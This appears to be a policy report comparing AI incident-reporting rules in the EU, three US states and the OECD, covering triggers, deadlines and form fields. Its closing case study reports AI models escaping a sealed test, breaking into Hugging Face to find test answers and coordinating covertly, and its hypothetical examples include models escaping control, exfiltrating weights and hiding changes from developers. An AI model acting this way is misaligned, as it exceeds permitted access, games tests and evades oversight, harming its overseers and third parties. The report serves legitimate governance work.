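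Visitors to AIM can filter entries by eight of the criteria, but some of the answer options differ from those the OECD published. AIM splits physical harm into death and injury, adds women to the list of affected stakeholders, and uses its own list of industries instead of the international classification. Separating deaths from injuries is an improvement and makes AIM closer to the EU form than the published criteria are.

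The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. But a rising share could mean more incidents or just more interest from journalists, and an accident that a company kept secret would not appear.

The OECD describes AIM as a "reality check" on whether its definitions and reporting framework work in practice. So far, AIM has used only what a language model can extract from news articles. These articles seldom explain how to reproduce a failure or whether training data caused it, so AIM is a weak test of the more technical criteria.

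The OECD planned to let people use the criteria to submit incidents directly to AIM, and was still developing the process in 2025. In September 2026 it still labeled AIM an automated media monitor in beta. Until submissions open, there will be little evidence on whether a developer and an injured customer would report the same severity, or even the same type of harm, for the same event.

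## Which events must be reported, and by when

California, New York and Illinois would clearly require a report of only one of the eight events in the table below. The EU code of practice would cover six, and all eight could be recorded under the OECD criteria.

The table assumes that one company's product falls under every instrument, so only the event varies. The company has signed the Code, has no exemption for older products, and sells a high-risk system that runs on its own frontier model. The three states share a column because their definitions match. Nobody has to report to the OECD, so the last column shows how its criteria would classify the event.

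### Eight events compared

The words in quotation marks decide each case. California requires reports within 15 days, and New York and Illinois require them within 72 hours.

| Event | High-risk template | Code report | State reports | OECD criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death: a wrong output kills a patient | Reportable, 10 days: "death of a person" | Reportable, 10 days: "death of a person" | Not reportable: no "loss of control" | Reportable as a serious incident: "death of a person" |
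| Mass casualties: the model attacks a hospital network on its own and 60 patients die | Reportable, 10 days: "death of a person" | Reportable, 5 days: "cyberattacks" | Reportable: "cyberattack" and "more than fifty people" | Reportable as a serious incident: "death of a person" |
| Discrimination at scale: a hiring tool rejects women throughout one country | Reportable, 15 days: "on a large scale" (draft guidance) | Reportable, 15 days: "infringement of obligations" | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Reportable as a serious incident: "serious violation of human rights" |
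| Infrastructure failure: a wrong command wrecks a power substation, with no injuries | Arguable, 2 days: the provider may have "equivalent" duties under other laws | Reportable, 2 days: "serious and irreversible disruption" | Not reportable: no injury, and no "evading the control" | Reportable as a serious incident: "serious and irreversible disruption" |
| Theft of model weights, with no injuries | Not reportable: none of the four harms | Reportable, 5 days: "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" | Not reportable: "results in death or bodily injury" | Reportable as a hazard: "potentially harmful" |
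| Deception: the model hides a change to log files from its developer | Not reportable: none of the four harms | Not reportable: no harm or security breach | Arguable: "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Reportable as a hazard: "potentially harmful" |
| Property damage: a fault burns down a €2 million warehouse | Reportable, 15 days: "serious harm to property" | Reportable, 15 days: "serious harm to property" | Not reportable: below "one billion dollars" | Reportable as a serious incident: "serious harm to property" |
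| Near miss: an operator cancels a wrong command just before it kills a worker | Not reportable: the event must lead to harm | Not reportable: the harm "ultimately did not" happen | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Reportable as a hazard: "potentially harmful" |

The EU's rules mostly cover ordinary harms, which a hiring tool or a control system can cause through a plain error. A single death is enough to require a report. A company must report if there is a reasonable likelihood that its system or model contributed to the harm, even without proof and even if the system did not behave unusually.

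Under the state laws, whether an event must be reported depends much more on the model's behavior. If the 60 patients had died because the model recommended the wrong doses, the developer would probably have nothing to report to the states, since a wrong dose is neither a loss of control nor one of the kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. But a loss of control that causes even a broken wrist must be reported.

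The state laws and the Code differ mainly in how much must already have gone wrong before a developer has to report. The serious risks they cover are largely the same. According to METR (2026), both require developers to assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and only the Code adds harmful manipulation.

METR's summary should be used with some care, because it shortens one of the Code's categories to "serious disruption to critical infrastructure", leaving out "irreversible". That word excludes most power cuts. Almost any large outage would count as serious under the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, which gives "disruption in social and economic activities" as an example. Whether an outage falls in the Code's category will therefore usually depend on whether the operator can undo the damage.

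#### An event that only the states might want to know about

The state definition is narrower than the EU's in most respects, but it also covers some events that the EU's does not. For example, if a model deceives its developer without harming anyone, the developer might have to report it in New York and California but not in the EU.

The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines deception, and its examples include a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. But deception is not among the events that start a reporting deadline in Commitment 9, so it becomes reportable only if it leads to harm or a serious security breach. A company may have to report an event to a US state even if the Code doesn't require a report.

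#### Potential harm

Of the four instruments, only the OECD criteria routinely cover potential harm. But EU laws cover it more often than the table suggests. The European Commission observes that they generally define incidents by their "actual or potential negative consequences". For example, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) requires operators of essential services to report incidents that significantly disrupt those services or could do so.

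The two approaches can apply to the same event. If an engineer stops an AI system just before it blacks out a city, the grid operator may have to notify its authority within 24 hours, but the company that made the AI system would have no serious incident to report under the AI Act. The authority responsible for AI might learn of the near miss only if the energy authority passed the information on.

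### Why stolen weights are reportable in Brussels but not in Sacramento

California's law and the Code describe the theft of model weights in similar terms, but California's definition adds "that results in death or bodily injury". A Freshfields briefing on the law also includes those words.

Under the Code, the breach itself is the reportable event. If thieves copy a signatory's model weights on 1 March 2027 and the signatory finds out on 3 March, it should report to the AI Office by 8 March.

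In California, no deadline starts on 3 March. If someone uses the stolen model in September and a person is injured, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. It may never discover the incident, because the thieves are running the model on their own hardware, where the developer has no logs, and they have strong reason to hide which model they used. The harm requirement therefore delays the report and also makes the duty to report depend on information that the developer may be unable to get because of the theft.

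One argument for California's approach is that developers may detect many minor intrusions, and a rule covering any unauthorized access to weights could produce reports about an employee who opened the wrong folder. A rule limited to weights that have left the company's control would also exclude those cases, without requiring an injury first.

A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it doesn't have to report a theft to the EU either, because the theft may not cause any of the four harms in the AI Act.

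### What starts each clock

A company usually learns about an incident in stages. It hears that something went wrong, finds signs that its model was involved, confirms the connection, and decides whether the event meets a legal definition. The reporting deadlines start at different stages.

| Stage | Clock that can start |
|---|---|
| The provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident | High-risk template: 2, 10 or 15 days |
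| The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred | New York and Illinois: 72 hours |
| The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Code report: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| The developer discovers the critical safety incident | California: 15 days |
| The developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred | New York's alternative start: 72 hours |

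A reporting deadline depends on when the period starts as well as how long it lasts. A 15-day period that starts with the first warning can end before a 10-day period that starts after a week of investigation. Summaries of these laws tend to compare only the lengths of the periods. METR, for instance, contrasts 72 hours in New York and Illinois with 15 days in California.

The "reasonable belief" standard gives a company the least room to delay reporting. Under the New York text published by the New York State Senate, the developer must have learned certain facts but need not have drawn the right conclusion from them. An official with access to the company's messages could show that an engineer had the crucial logs on Monday, even if managers refused to believe them until Friday.

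"Awareness" and "discovery" depend more on what the company concluded. California's reporting section, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, sets the deadline at 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer that has found a death and a loss of control could argue that it hasn't discovered a critical safety incident until it knows that the loss of control caused the death. Under that reading, a developer that investigates slowly gets more time to report.

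None of the starting points deals with a company that avoids looking for incidents. A developer with poor logs may not learn the facts that would support a reasonable belief. The Code handles this best because it separately requires signatories to look for information about serious incidents.

An early start also means that some reports will turn out to be wrong. That is tolerable if a company can correct the record easily. The draft high-risk template lets a provider close a case as non-reportable, and the state laws allow amended reports.

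Two further rules can make a report due sooner than the main deadline suggests. Under Article 73, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the time taken to report must "take account of the severity" of the incident, so a provider shouldn't assume it always has 15 days. The states also require a warning to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of when a developer "discovers" that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk. New York and Illinois use reasonable belief as the starting point for the ordinary report, so on a literal reading its longer reporting period could start before the 24 hours do.

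### A worked example: 10 January 2028

A company uses its frontier model in its own high-risk system for running a power grid. At 09:00 on Monday 10 January 2028, the company detects that the model has escaped its control and that a maintenance worker on the grid has died. At 09:00 on Wednesday 12 January, engineers confirm that the model switched on the line that killed the worker.

The grid is in one EU member state. The company has signed the Code, and its model falls under all three state laws. The state definitions don't require the death to happen in the United States.

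The system must also be new enough for the high-risk rules, which apply to infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027. The example therefore assumes that the whole product line went on sale after that date.

The table counts calendar days, starting with the day after the trigger, and ignores any rule that extends a deadline falling on a weekend.

| Report | Limit | Due if detection starts the clock | Due if confirmation starts it | Is the later date defensible? |
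|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency warning in all three states, if the model still endangers people | 24 hours | Tuesday 11 January, 09:00 | Thursday 13 January, 09:00 | Arguable |
| New York | 72 hours | Thursday 13 January, 09:00 | Saturday 15 January, 09:00 | Probably not |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Thursday 13 January, 09:00 | Saturday 15 January, 09:00 | Probably not |
| Code report, if the escape was also a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Saturday 15 January | Monday 17 January | Arguable |
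| Code report for the death alone | 10 days | Thursday 20 January | Saturday 22 January | Arguable |
| High-risk template, if the provider has no equivalent duty | 10 days | Thursday 20 January | Saturday 22 January | Probably not |
| California | 15 days | Tuesday 25 January | Thursday 27 January | Arguable |

Every date moves by two days on paper, but the company can't always rely on the later date. In New York and Illinois, the facts known on Monday morning probably supported a reasonable belief, because the model controlled the grid, it had escaped, and someone working on the grid was dead. New York's alternative starting point, the company's own determination, doesn't help if those facts were already sufficient. The answer might be different if the worker had died on a section of the grid that the model was not known to control.

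The case for the later date is also weak for the high-risk template. After a death, a provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship. The company had grounds for suspicion on Monday, so it should have sent at least an incomplete report straight away, even if the outer limit was 22 January.

The company's best argument for waiting is in California, where the definition requires a loss of control *causing* death. The company linked the escape to the death only on Wednesday. Until then, it arguably hadn't discovered a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour deadline for the emergency warning hadn't started, even if the model was still switching power lines on and off. A sensible company would call the emergency services on Monday regardless.

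The Code falls in between. The company knew on Monday that its model had escaped, but didn't learn until Wednesday that the model was involved in the death. A literal reading supports the later date, but the Code also covers suspected causes, so the earlier date, 20 January, is safer. If the escape involved the model copying its own weights or breaking into other computers, the five-day limit would apply instead.

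The date of the initial Code report also sets the deadline for the first update. If the company files on 20 January and the incident is still unresolved, it must file an update by 17 February. If it resolves the incident on 1 March, the final report is due by 30 April, whichever event set the deadline for the initial report.

#### The power-grid exception

If the European Commission keeps the draft guidance's exception for infrastructure systems, the company would not have to file a high-risk report for the worker's death, because it would use that template only for infringements of fundamental rights.

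Other EU laws on critical infrastructure have their own deadlines. CER requires a notification within 24 hours. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. If the escape was a significant incident under NIS2 and the grid operator also learned of it at 09:00 on 10 January, the early warning would be due by 09:00 on 11 January and the fuller notification by 09:00 on 13 January. If the operator sent the fuller notification on 13 January, the final report would be due by 13 February. Confirming the AI model's role wouldn't change these dates, because they depend on when the operator learned of the incident.

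If the company owes a high-risk report, it must send that report to a national authority, even though it developed both the model and the system. The European Union's 2026 amendments make an exception for critical infrastructure. The law firm Cooley's summary omits this exception. The Code report would still go to the AI Office.

#### Two changes to the facts

If the grid operator had noticed the incident on Saturday 8 January and told the company only on Monday, the high-risk deadline could be 18 January instead of 20 January. The company's other reporting dates would stay the same, because they depend on what the developer itself knew.

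If the model had also destroyed a substation that would take years to replace, the deadline for the Code report, counted from detection, would be 12 January. The high-risk template would be due the same day unless the infrastructure exception removed the duty to report. A company that waited for its engineers to confirm the cause would have used up the whole reporting period.

### Differences of length and differences of concept

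A shared record can handle deadlines of different lengths fairly easily. If it contains the exact time of detection, software can calculate that New York's report is due 72 hours later and California's 15 days later. The order of the deadlines also helps here because the state reports require the least information and two of them are due first. The company can use the remaining week before 20 January to prepare the longer Code report.

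Because reporting deadlines start from different events, the record should separately store the times when the deployer learned of the event, when the developer detected it, when the developer first suspected its model was involved, when it confirmed the connection, and when its lawyers reached a conclusion. A lawyer would still have to decide when the facts first supported a reasonable belief, but the stored times would make it possible to check that decision.

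The reporting triggers differ in ways that calculation can't reconcile. Some require that harm has happened, so a near miss can be a complete OECD record without counting as an incident under either state's law. Some depend on the harm alone, as the EU's mostly do, while others also depend on how the model behaved. The kind of harm matters too, since unlawfully rejecting a thousand job applicants doesn't meet a trigger that requires bodily injury.

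Because of these differences, a company can keep one shared record of the facts, but it needs to decide separately under each law whether the incident is reportable, and to record its reasons. It also needs to open the record before it knows whether any law applies. If it waits until a lawyer has identified a reportable incident, the record will leave out near misses, and it may be impossible to reconstruct when the early events happened.

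These differences also make official totals hard to compare. The European Union could receive fifty reports and California none about the same models in the same year.

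## The fields side by side

Only three fields appear on all four lists: a date, an account of what happened and a reason for reporting. Their meanings differ slightly from list to list.

The table below matches the forms' fields to 24 pieces of information. Each cell gives a field's number or wording, followed by how the field relates to the information on the left. For example, "narrower" means that the field covers only part of that information. A dash means that the form has no matching field.

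The high-risk column uses the numbers from the European Commission's draft form, and the Code column follows act legal's list of nine items. The state column uses the statutory wording, which Counsel Stack reproduces for California and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) reproduces for New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same contents for Illinois's reporting channel. The last column gives the OECD's criterion numbers.

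| Information | High-risk template | Code report | State report | OECD criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last day of the incident | 1.2b: same | Item 1: same | Date: narrower | 5, first known occurrence: narrower |
| Day the company detected it | 1.2c: same | — | — | — |
| Day the company concluded it had to report | 1.2d: same | — | — | — |
| Day the company sent the report | 1.2a: same | — | — | — |
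| Who is reporting | 1.3.1 to 1.3.4: same | — | — | 4: same |
| Developer | 1.3.2, provider: same | — | — | 9, developer or deployer: broader |
| Product and version | 2.1 and 2.2: broader | — | — | 8: same |
| Underlying general-purpose model and version | — | Item 4: same | — | — |
| Countries where it happened | 1.1a, one authority: narrower | — | — | 6: same |
| Why the event is reportable | 1.2g, classification: narrower | Item 2, harm: overlapping | Reasons: same | 10 and 11, severity and harm type: overlapping |
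| Type of harm | 1.2g: narrower | Item 2, harm and victims: broader | Reasons: overlapping | 11: same |
| Severity | — | — | — | 10: same |
| Who was affected, and how many | 3.2a, number of users: narrower | Item 2: overlapping | — | 12 and 14: broader |
| Account of what happened | 3.1a: broader | Items 2 and 3: broader | Statement: same | 2: same |
| Chain of events | 3.1a, likely causality: overlapping | Item 3: same | — | 3, link to the system: overlapping |
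| Root cause | 4.2a: same | Item 8: same | — | 13, 21, 22 and 24: narrower |
| Evidence | — | Item 5, description only: narrower | — | 7: same |
| Corrective action, taken and planned | 3.2c and 4.1b: narrower | Item 6: same | — | 27: narrower |
| Advice to authorities | — | Item 7: same | — | — |
| Internal use | — | — | Internal use: same | — |
| Related near misses | — | Item 9, connected patterns: broader | — | — |
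| Other reports already made | 1.3.5: same | — | — | — |
| Report status | 1.2e: same | — | — | — |
| Reference number | 1.1b: same | — | — | — |

Eleven of the 24 rows have an entry in only one column, and six of those entries belong to the high-risk template. Four rows have an entry in every column, but a state report uses a single field for two of them, the type of harm and the reason for reporting.

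### The common core

The account of what happened is the easiest of the three shared items to reuse. All four lists allow a prose description, so a company can write one paragraph and paste it into each form. The company may have to add the likely cause for the high-risk template and a dated sequence of events for the Code.

The reason for reporting is harder to carry over from one form to another. A developer reporting to California has to explain in words why the incident meets the state's definition. A provider using the high-risk template ticks a box such as "Death", because the legal test in the AI Act depends mostly on the harm. The Code has no field for the reason, so the AI Office has to infer it from the harm described in item 2. The OECD fields for severity and type of harm show how bad an event was, but not which law it falls under.

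A ticked "Death" box therefore can't serve as the reason in a state report. If a patient died because a model escaped its developer's control, the developer must add the loss of control, for which the high-risk template has no specific field.

The core is even smaller for a minimal OECD report, which doesn't have to include a date.

The core omits the reporter's identity because neither the Code's nine items nor the states' four include it. The portal or covering email will presumably show who sent the report, but a database built only from the listed items would have no column for the company's name.

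### Why the dates do not match

Suppose a company's frontier model runs the machines in a factory. On 1 June the model stops applying a safety limit, and on 4 June a machine burns a worker. Engineers notice the problem on 9 June and fix it on 12 June. On 15 June the company's lawyers conclude that the company must report the incident.

| Form | Dates it would contain |
|---|---|
| High-risk template | 1 to 12 June (incident), 9 June (detection), 15 June (conclusion that the law requires a report), and the day of submission |
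| Code report | 1 to 12 June |
| State report | One day, probably 1 or 4 June |
| OECD criteria | 1 June |

There is a good case for putting 4 June, the day the machine burned the worker, on the state report. A loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so on a literal reading there was no such incident until then. None of the other forms has a separate field for the date of the injury, not even the high-risk template, which has five date fields for the incident and the report.

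The "end date" on the Commission's form is also ambiguous. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that it could be the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped or was put right. If the worker left the hospital on 30 June, the two readings would be 18 days apart. The paper's proposed template uses the day the system returned to normal functioning.

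The forms also differ in how exact a date must be. The Code accepts a best approximation, while the high-risk template requires a year, month and day and has no way to mark a date as an estimate. If a company's engineers knew only that the problem began "in early June", the company could write that in a Code report but would have to choose a day for the template. Anyone who later read both reports might take the chosen day for a fact. Sidhu and colleagues would avoid this by having reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

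The detection field has a smaller flaw. It is labelled as the "date and time of detection", but the format printed beside it has no place for the time. New York and Illinois count their deadlines in hours, so an official who knew only that the company detected the problem on 9 June couldn't tell whether a 72-hour period ended on the morning or evening of 12 June.

California's law doesn't specify which day its single date refers to, so nobody could safely copy that date into a field for the first day of the incident.

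### The harm lists, value by value

The Code and the states have no list of harms for a reporter to choose from, so the table uses the harms that determine the Code's deadlines and those in the states' definition of a critical safety incident.

| Harm | High-risk template | Code | States | OECD criterion 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | "Death" | Death of a person | Death | "Physical" |
| Physical injury or illness | "Harm to a person's health" | Serious harm to health | Bodily injury | "Physical" |
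| Psychological harm | "Harm to a person's health" | Serious harm to health | Not listed | "Psychological" |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Two boxes: "management" and "operation" | Serious and irreversible disruption | Not listed | "Public interest/critical infrastructure" |
| Violation of rights | Infringement of EU-law obligations | The same | Not listed | "Human or fundamental rights" |
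| Damage to property | "Harm to property" | Serious harm to property | Above $1 billion, as part of catastrophic risk | "Economic/property" |
| Financial loss with nothing damaged | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | "Economic/property" |
| Damage to the environment | "Harm to environment" | Serious harm to the environment | Not listed | "Environmental" |
| Damage to reputation | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | "Reputational" |
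| Security breach | Perhaps "All other reportable incidents" | Serious cybersecurity breach | Theft of weights, if it causes death or injury | "Other" |
| Deception of the developer | Not listed | Not listed | Fourth category | "Other" |

Environmental damage is the closest match. The high-risk template, the Code and the OECD list each have a separate label for it, with roughly the same scope. The state definition doesn't mention it.

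Most of the other labels are divided differently from list to list. For example, the high-risk template has separate boxes for death and health, which the OECD list combines. A company starting from an OECD report could use criterion 12 to tell death from injury, but that criterion is optional. The template also follows the wording of the AI Act in separating disruption of infrastructure management from disruption of its operation. None of the other lists does this, so a company starting from one of them would need to check the facts of the incident again to choose a box.

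A match between labels also says nothing about thresholds, which differ enormously for property damage.

Some researchers would collect more about harm than any of the four lists do. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center at Georgetown University, proposes recording how often the harm occurs, whether anyone can remedy it, and its "optionality". They warn that some facts, such as whether a harm can be remedied, may be difficult to assess when the first report is due. Questions about such facts would be better made optional or left for a follow-up.

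### Fields found on only one form

Most fields that appear on only one of the forms collect information that the receiving body has a reason to want. Removing them to make the forms match would lose that information.

The state reports include a question about *internal use*, which covers models that outsiders can't observe. Customers, journalists and researchers may eventually notice problems with a public chatbot, but if a developer uses an unreleased model only on its own servers, the state depends almost entirely on the developer to learn of an accident. Officials can also use the answer to connect an incident to the developer's periodic summaries of internal-use risk. A Code report can cover the same incident, since the Code applies throughout a model's life, but the AI Office would have to infer from the narrative that the model was unreleased.

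The Code's field for *advice to authorities* is useful in the first days of an incident. A developer that has just found a new way around its safeguards may know better than any official which other companies are exposed and what they should switch off. The developer might recommend whatever is most convenient for itself, but the AI Office can ignore the advice. The Code's other two unique fields in the crosswalk help with diagnosis. The model version shows which other products may have the same fault, and the record of near misses shows whether there was any warning.

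The high-risk template includes *batch and serial numbers*, so a regulator can order the withdrawal of one faulty production run and leave other units in use. The OECD list has no such field, even though it was based partly on a product-recall portal.

The EU template has fields for a reference number, the report's status and the date of the next report, which are used to manage a case over several months. It is also the only form with a question on whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment since the incident. That question reflects a wider duty in the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep managing risks after a sale.

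The fields that only the OECD includes are mostly useful for statistics. Severity, breadth of deployment, level of autonomy and license type would do little to help an official respond to a single accident, but across thousands of reports they could show, for example, whether incidents become more severe as systems act with less human supervision. A company would have little reason of its own to fill in the license type, which may be why that field is optional.

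### How much of one form can fill another

The next table shows how many fields on one form (the target) could be filled in from a completed report on another (the source). A field counts as filled *in full* if the source collects everything the field needs. It counts as filled *in part* if the source collects only some of the information, or collects it as free text when the target requires a choice from a list.

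The count assumes a final report with every optional field answered and free text that contains only what its instructions ask for. Any narrative can supply a title, and any day within a date range can serve as the date on a state report.

The table counts 31 fields in the high-risk template, including the 29 lettered fields that don't collect contact details and two unlettered entries about reports under other laws. It counts 28 in the OECD list. It leaves out the OECD's "additional information" field and the template's box for general comments. Contact details can still help to fill fields on other forms.

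| Source | High-risk template (31) | Code report (9) | State report (4) | OECD criteria (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk template | | In full: 1 (11%). At least in part: 5 (56%) | In full: 2 (50%). At least in part: 3 (75%) | In full: 6 (21%). At least in part: 19 (68%) |
| Code report | In full: 5 (16%). At least in part: 9 (29%) | | In full: 2 (50%). At least in part: 3 (75%) | In full: 3 (11%). At least in part: 16 (57%) |
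| State report | In full: 0. At least in part: 3 (10%) | In full: 0. At least in part: 3 (33%) | | In full: 2 (7%). At least in part: 5 (18%) |
| OECD criteria | In full: 6 (19%). At least in part: 14 (45%) | In full: 1 (11%). At least in part: 6 (67%) | In full: 2 (50%). At least in part: 3 (75%) | |

Excluding the very short state report, no form provides enough information to fill in more than about a fifth of another form's fields. The best result comes from using the high-risk template to fill in the OECD list. Six criteria carry over in full (title, description, submitter, date, product and developer), and another 13 carry over in part. For example, the template's free text on remedial actions contains the information for OECD criterion 27, but someone still has to classify each action as prevention, mitigation, ceasing or remediation.

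Every longer form contains all the information needed for the same two state fields, the date and the short statement, but none covers the question about internal use. A company could complete a detailed Code report, including a root cause analysis, and still lack an answer needed for a state form with four questions. This gap would be very easy to fix because the missing answer is a yes or a no.

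State reports contain little of the information that the other forms require. A developer that files in New York after three days and then starts its Code report will have a draft of the narrative, one date and some of the information about harm, but will need to gather nearly everything else.

#### What the percentages leave out

The counts weight every field equally, so a firmware version adds as much as the account of what happened. This favors the OECD list, because several of its criteria each cover a separate possible cause, and a single root cause analysis can partly answer all of them.

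The figures also reflect only the information that a form guarantees. If a developer put the model's name, the number of victims and the cause into California's "short and plain statement", the figures would greatly understate what that report contains.

Several of the decisions are debatable. For example, in this count a general-purpose model and a product built on it are different things, as they are in the AI Act. Accepting the name of one as a partial answer to a question about the other would raise four of the twelve results, but partial matches would still greatly outnumber full ones between the three longer forms.

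Completing one of these forms, however thoroughly, doesn't satisfy the law behind another. California and New York can accept a report made under other rules in place of one made under their own, but only if those rules are federal and the state office has designated them as substantially equivalent or stricter. New York would also require a copy of the report at the same time as the federal authorities received it. An EU report can't qualify, even though a Code report contains much more than either state requires.

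### Earlier published comparisons

No published field-by-field comparison appears to cover all four instruments. The closest is by Sidhu and colleagues, who compare the European Commission's fields with those of the OECD and CSET under four headings: timelines, systems, causes and impact. They quote the state laws' definition of an incident but don't compare the states' fields.

Their findings mostly agree with the crosswalk above. They observe that the Commission's form concentrates on identifying a specific product, while the OECD asks more about how people use the system and how autonomous it is. The Commission asks for little about causes at first and leaves the root cause to the final report, whereas the OECD offers detailed categories from the start. They attribute the differences in what the forms ask about the system to a lack of agreement about whether reports should explain incidents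 or just identify those worth investigating. That explanation is persuasive for the EU and the OECD, but it can't be complete, because the two EU forms also differ from each other.

The paper cites the Commission's template for general-purpose models, but the fields it describes, such as the EU database number, the batch number and the firmware version, belong to the high-risk template. Its remark that the Commission "focuses narrowly on users" is fair for the high-risk form but would be wrong for a Code report, which has to describe the victim or affected group whether or not they used the model.

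Public databases also differ in the fields they record, even though they have no legal definitions to satisfy. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and found only six compatible fields. The AI Incident Database had no fields for the affected country or sector, and the AIAAIC Repository recorded less about who was harmed. To address this problem, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) combines existing fields into one list and adds the cause, the severity and distinct types of harm.

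*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) compares incident databases with reporting required by regulation. It notes that databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, and it quotes the draft Code's requirements for a chain of events and a root cause analysis as examples of what regulation can add. The crosswalk supports this for the EU but not for California and New York, whose four fields would tell an investigator less about causes than a good newspaper article might.

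*FLARE-AI* (2026) is the widest comparison of forms for reporting flaws and incidents. It examined 12 forms field by field, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, several security organizations and the OECD's monitor. It checked whether the forms collect evidence and the steps to reproduce a problem, which are basic questions in software security because engineers usually need to reproduce a bug before they can fix it. Of the four lists here, only the OECD's has fields for both. The Code comes close because it includes a description of the evidence and a request for the inputs that led to the harmful output.

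Comparisons of national laws tend to leave out the American states. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* excludes the United States and China, and notes that the trigger and compute threshold in California's SB 53 have no counterpart in the instruments it maps. It uses the OECD's definition of a serious incident to decide which events count as reportable. Of its 105 records on incident reporting, 27 are provisions that require or recommend some kind of report, and 78 confirm that no such provision exists. Much of the world therefore has no fields to compare yet, and a government writing its first form could still choose fields that match another jurisdiction's.

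## One incident entered on every form: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had tried to seal the test off from the internet and had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see the full extent of their skills. The models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

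Hugging Face noticed the breach first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system that reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. By then it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models involved were its own. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. The other, which did most of the damage, was an unreleased research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls Internal Model 1.

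### The forms filled in from public facts

The table shows each form filled in for the breach, as if a report were due. "Known" means the answer is available from public sources, "unknown" means it does not appear to be public, and "not asked" means the form has no field for it.

| Information | High-risk template | Code report | State report | OECD criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | Known: 8 to 13 July | Known: 8 to 13 July | Known: 11 July | Known: 8 July |
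| Detection by the developer | Known: 19 July | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Conclusion that a report was due | Unknown | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| System or model | Known in part: GPT-5.6 Sol, but no product name for the other model | Known in part: both models, but not their exact versions | Not asked | Known in part: both models, but not their exact versions |
| Country | Unknown: no obvious receiving authority | Not asked | Not asked | Known in part: United States |
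| Classification or reason | Known in part: perhaps "all other reportable incidents" | Not asked | Unknown: no category clearly applies | Known: "AI incident" |
| Harm and victims | Unknown: number of users affected | Known: data and credentials at Hugging Face, and accounts elsewhere | Not asked | Known: property and reputation of a business |
| What happened | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Root cause | Known: four patterns of misbehavior | Known: the same | Not asked | Known in part: model behavior and interaction between systems |
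| Evidence | Not asked | Known: activity logs and records of the models' reasoning | Not asked | Known: published reports |
| Response | Known: tests stopped, research model deactivated | Known: the same | Not asked | Known: the same |
| Advice to authorities | Not asked | Unknown | Not asked | Not asked |
| Earlier warnings | Not asked | Known: unauthorized internet access in May | Not asked | Not asked |
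| Internal use | Not asked | Not asked | Known: yes | Not asked |

#### When it began and who noticed

The dates depend on what counts as the incident. Agents in an OpenAI training run began leaving each other messages on 12 May and first reached the internet on 26 May. They got online again on 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the affected system, and broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The table stops at 13 July because *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI defined as the incident. But agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July. A company could defend a report covering six days or one covering more than two months, but only the longer report would show how much warning there had been.

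None of the forms has a field for the date the victim noticed the incident. The high-risk template comes closest, with contact details for whoever first reported it. In its July statement, OpenAI credits its own security team with discovering the activity, while the law firm HSF Kramer writes that OpenAI became aware only after Hugging Face's disclosure. The August timeline fits both accounts, since OpenAI's alert came from its own monitoring but three days after Hugging Face had gone public. An official who saw only OpenAI's detection date would not learn that Hugging Face had detected the activity earlier.

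#### Two models and a harm without a box

The high-risk template has room for one system, with a registration number and an intended purpose. An unreleased research model has no registration number, and its purpose that week was testing. A Code report could name both models, although the name "Internal Model 1" would be of little help to an official trying to identify later products based on it. The report would also need to specify what each model did. OpenAI attributes the main break-in to the research model, but says GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

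Many copies of the models were also working together, which OpenAI treats as one of the causes. Only the OECD list has a specific field for this, criterion 24, which covers the interaction of several AI systems.

The harm is hard to classify under the EU and state rules. Nobody was hurt. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials but has not said what that cost, so outsiders cannot apply the Commission's 5% test for property damage. If any of the stolen data was personal, the breach might count as an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

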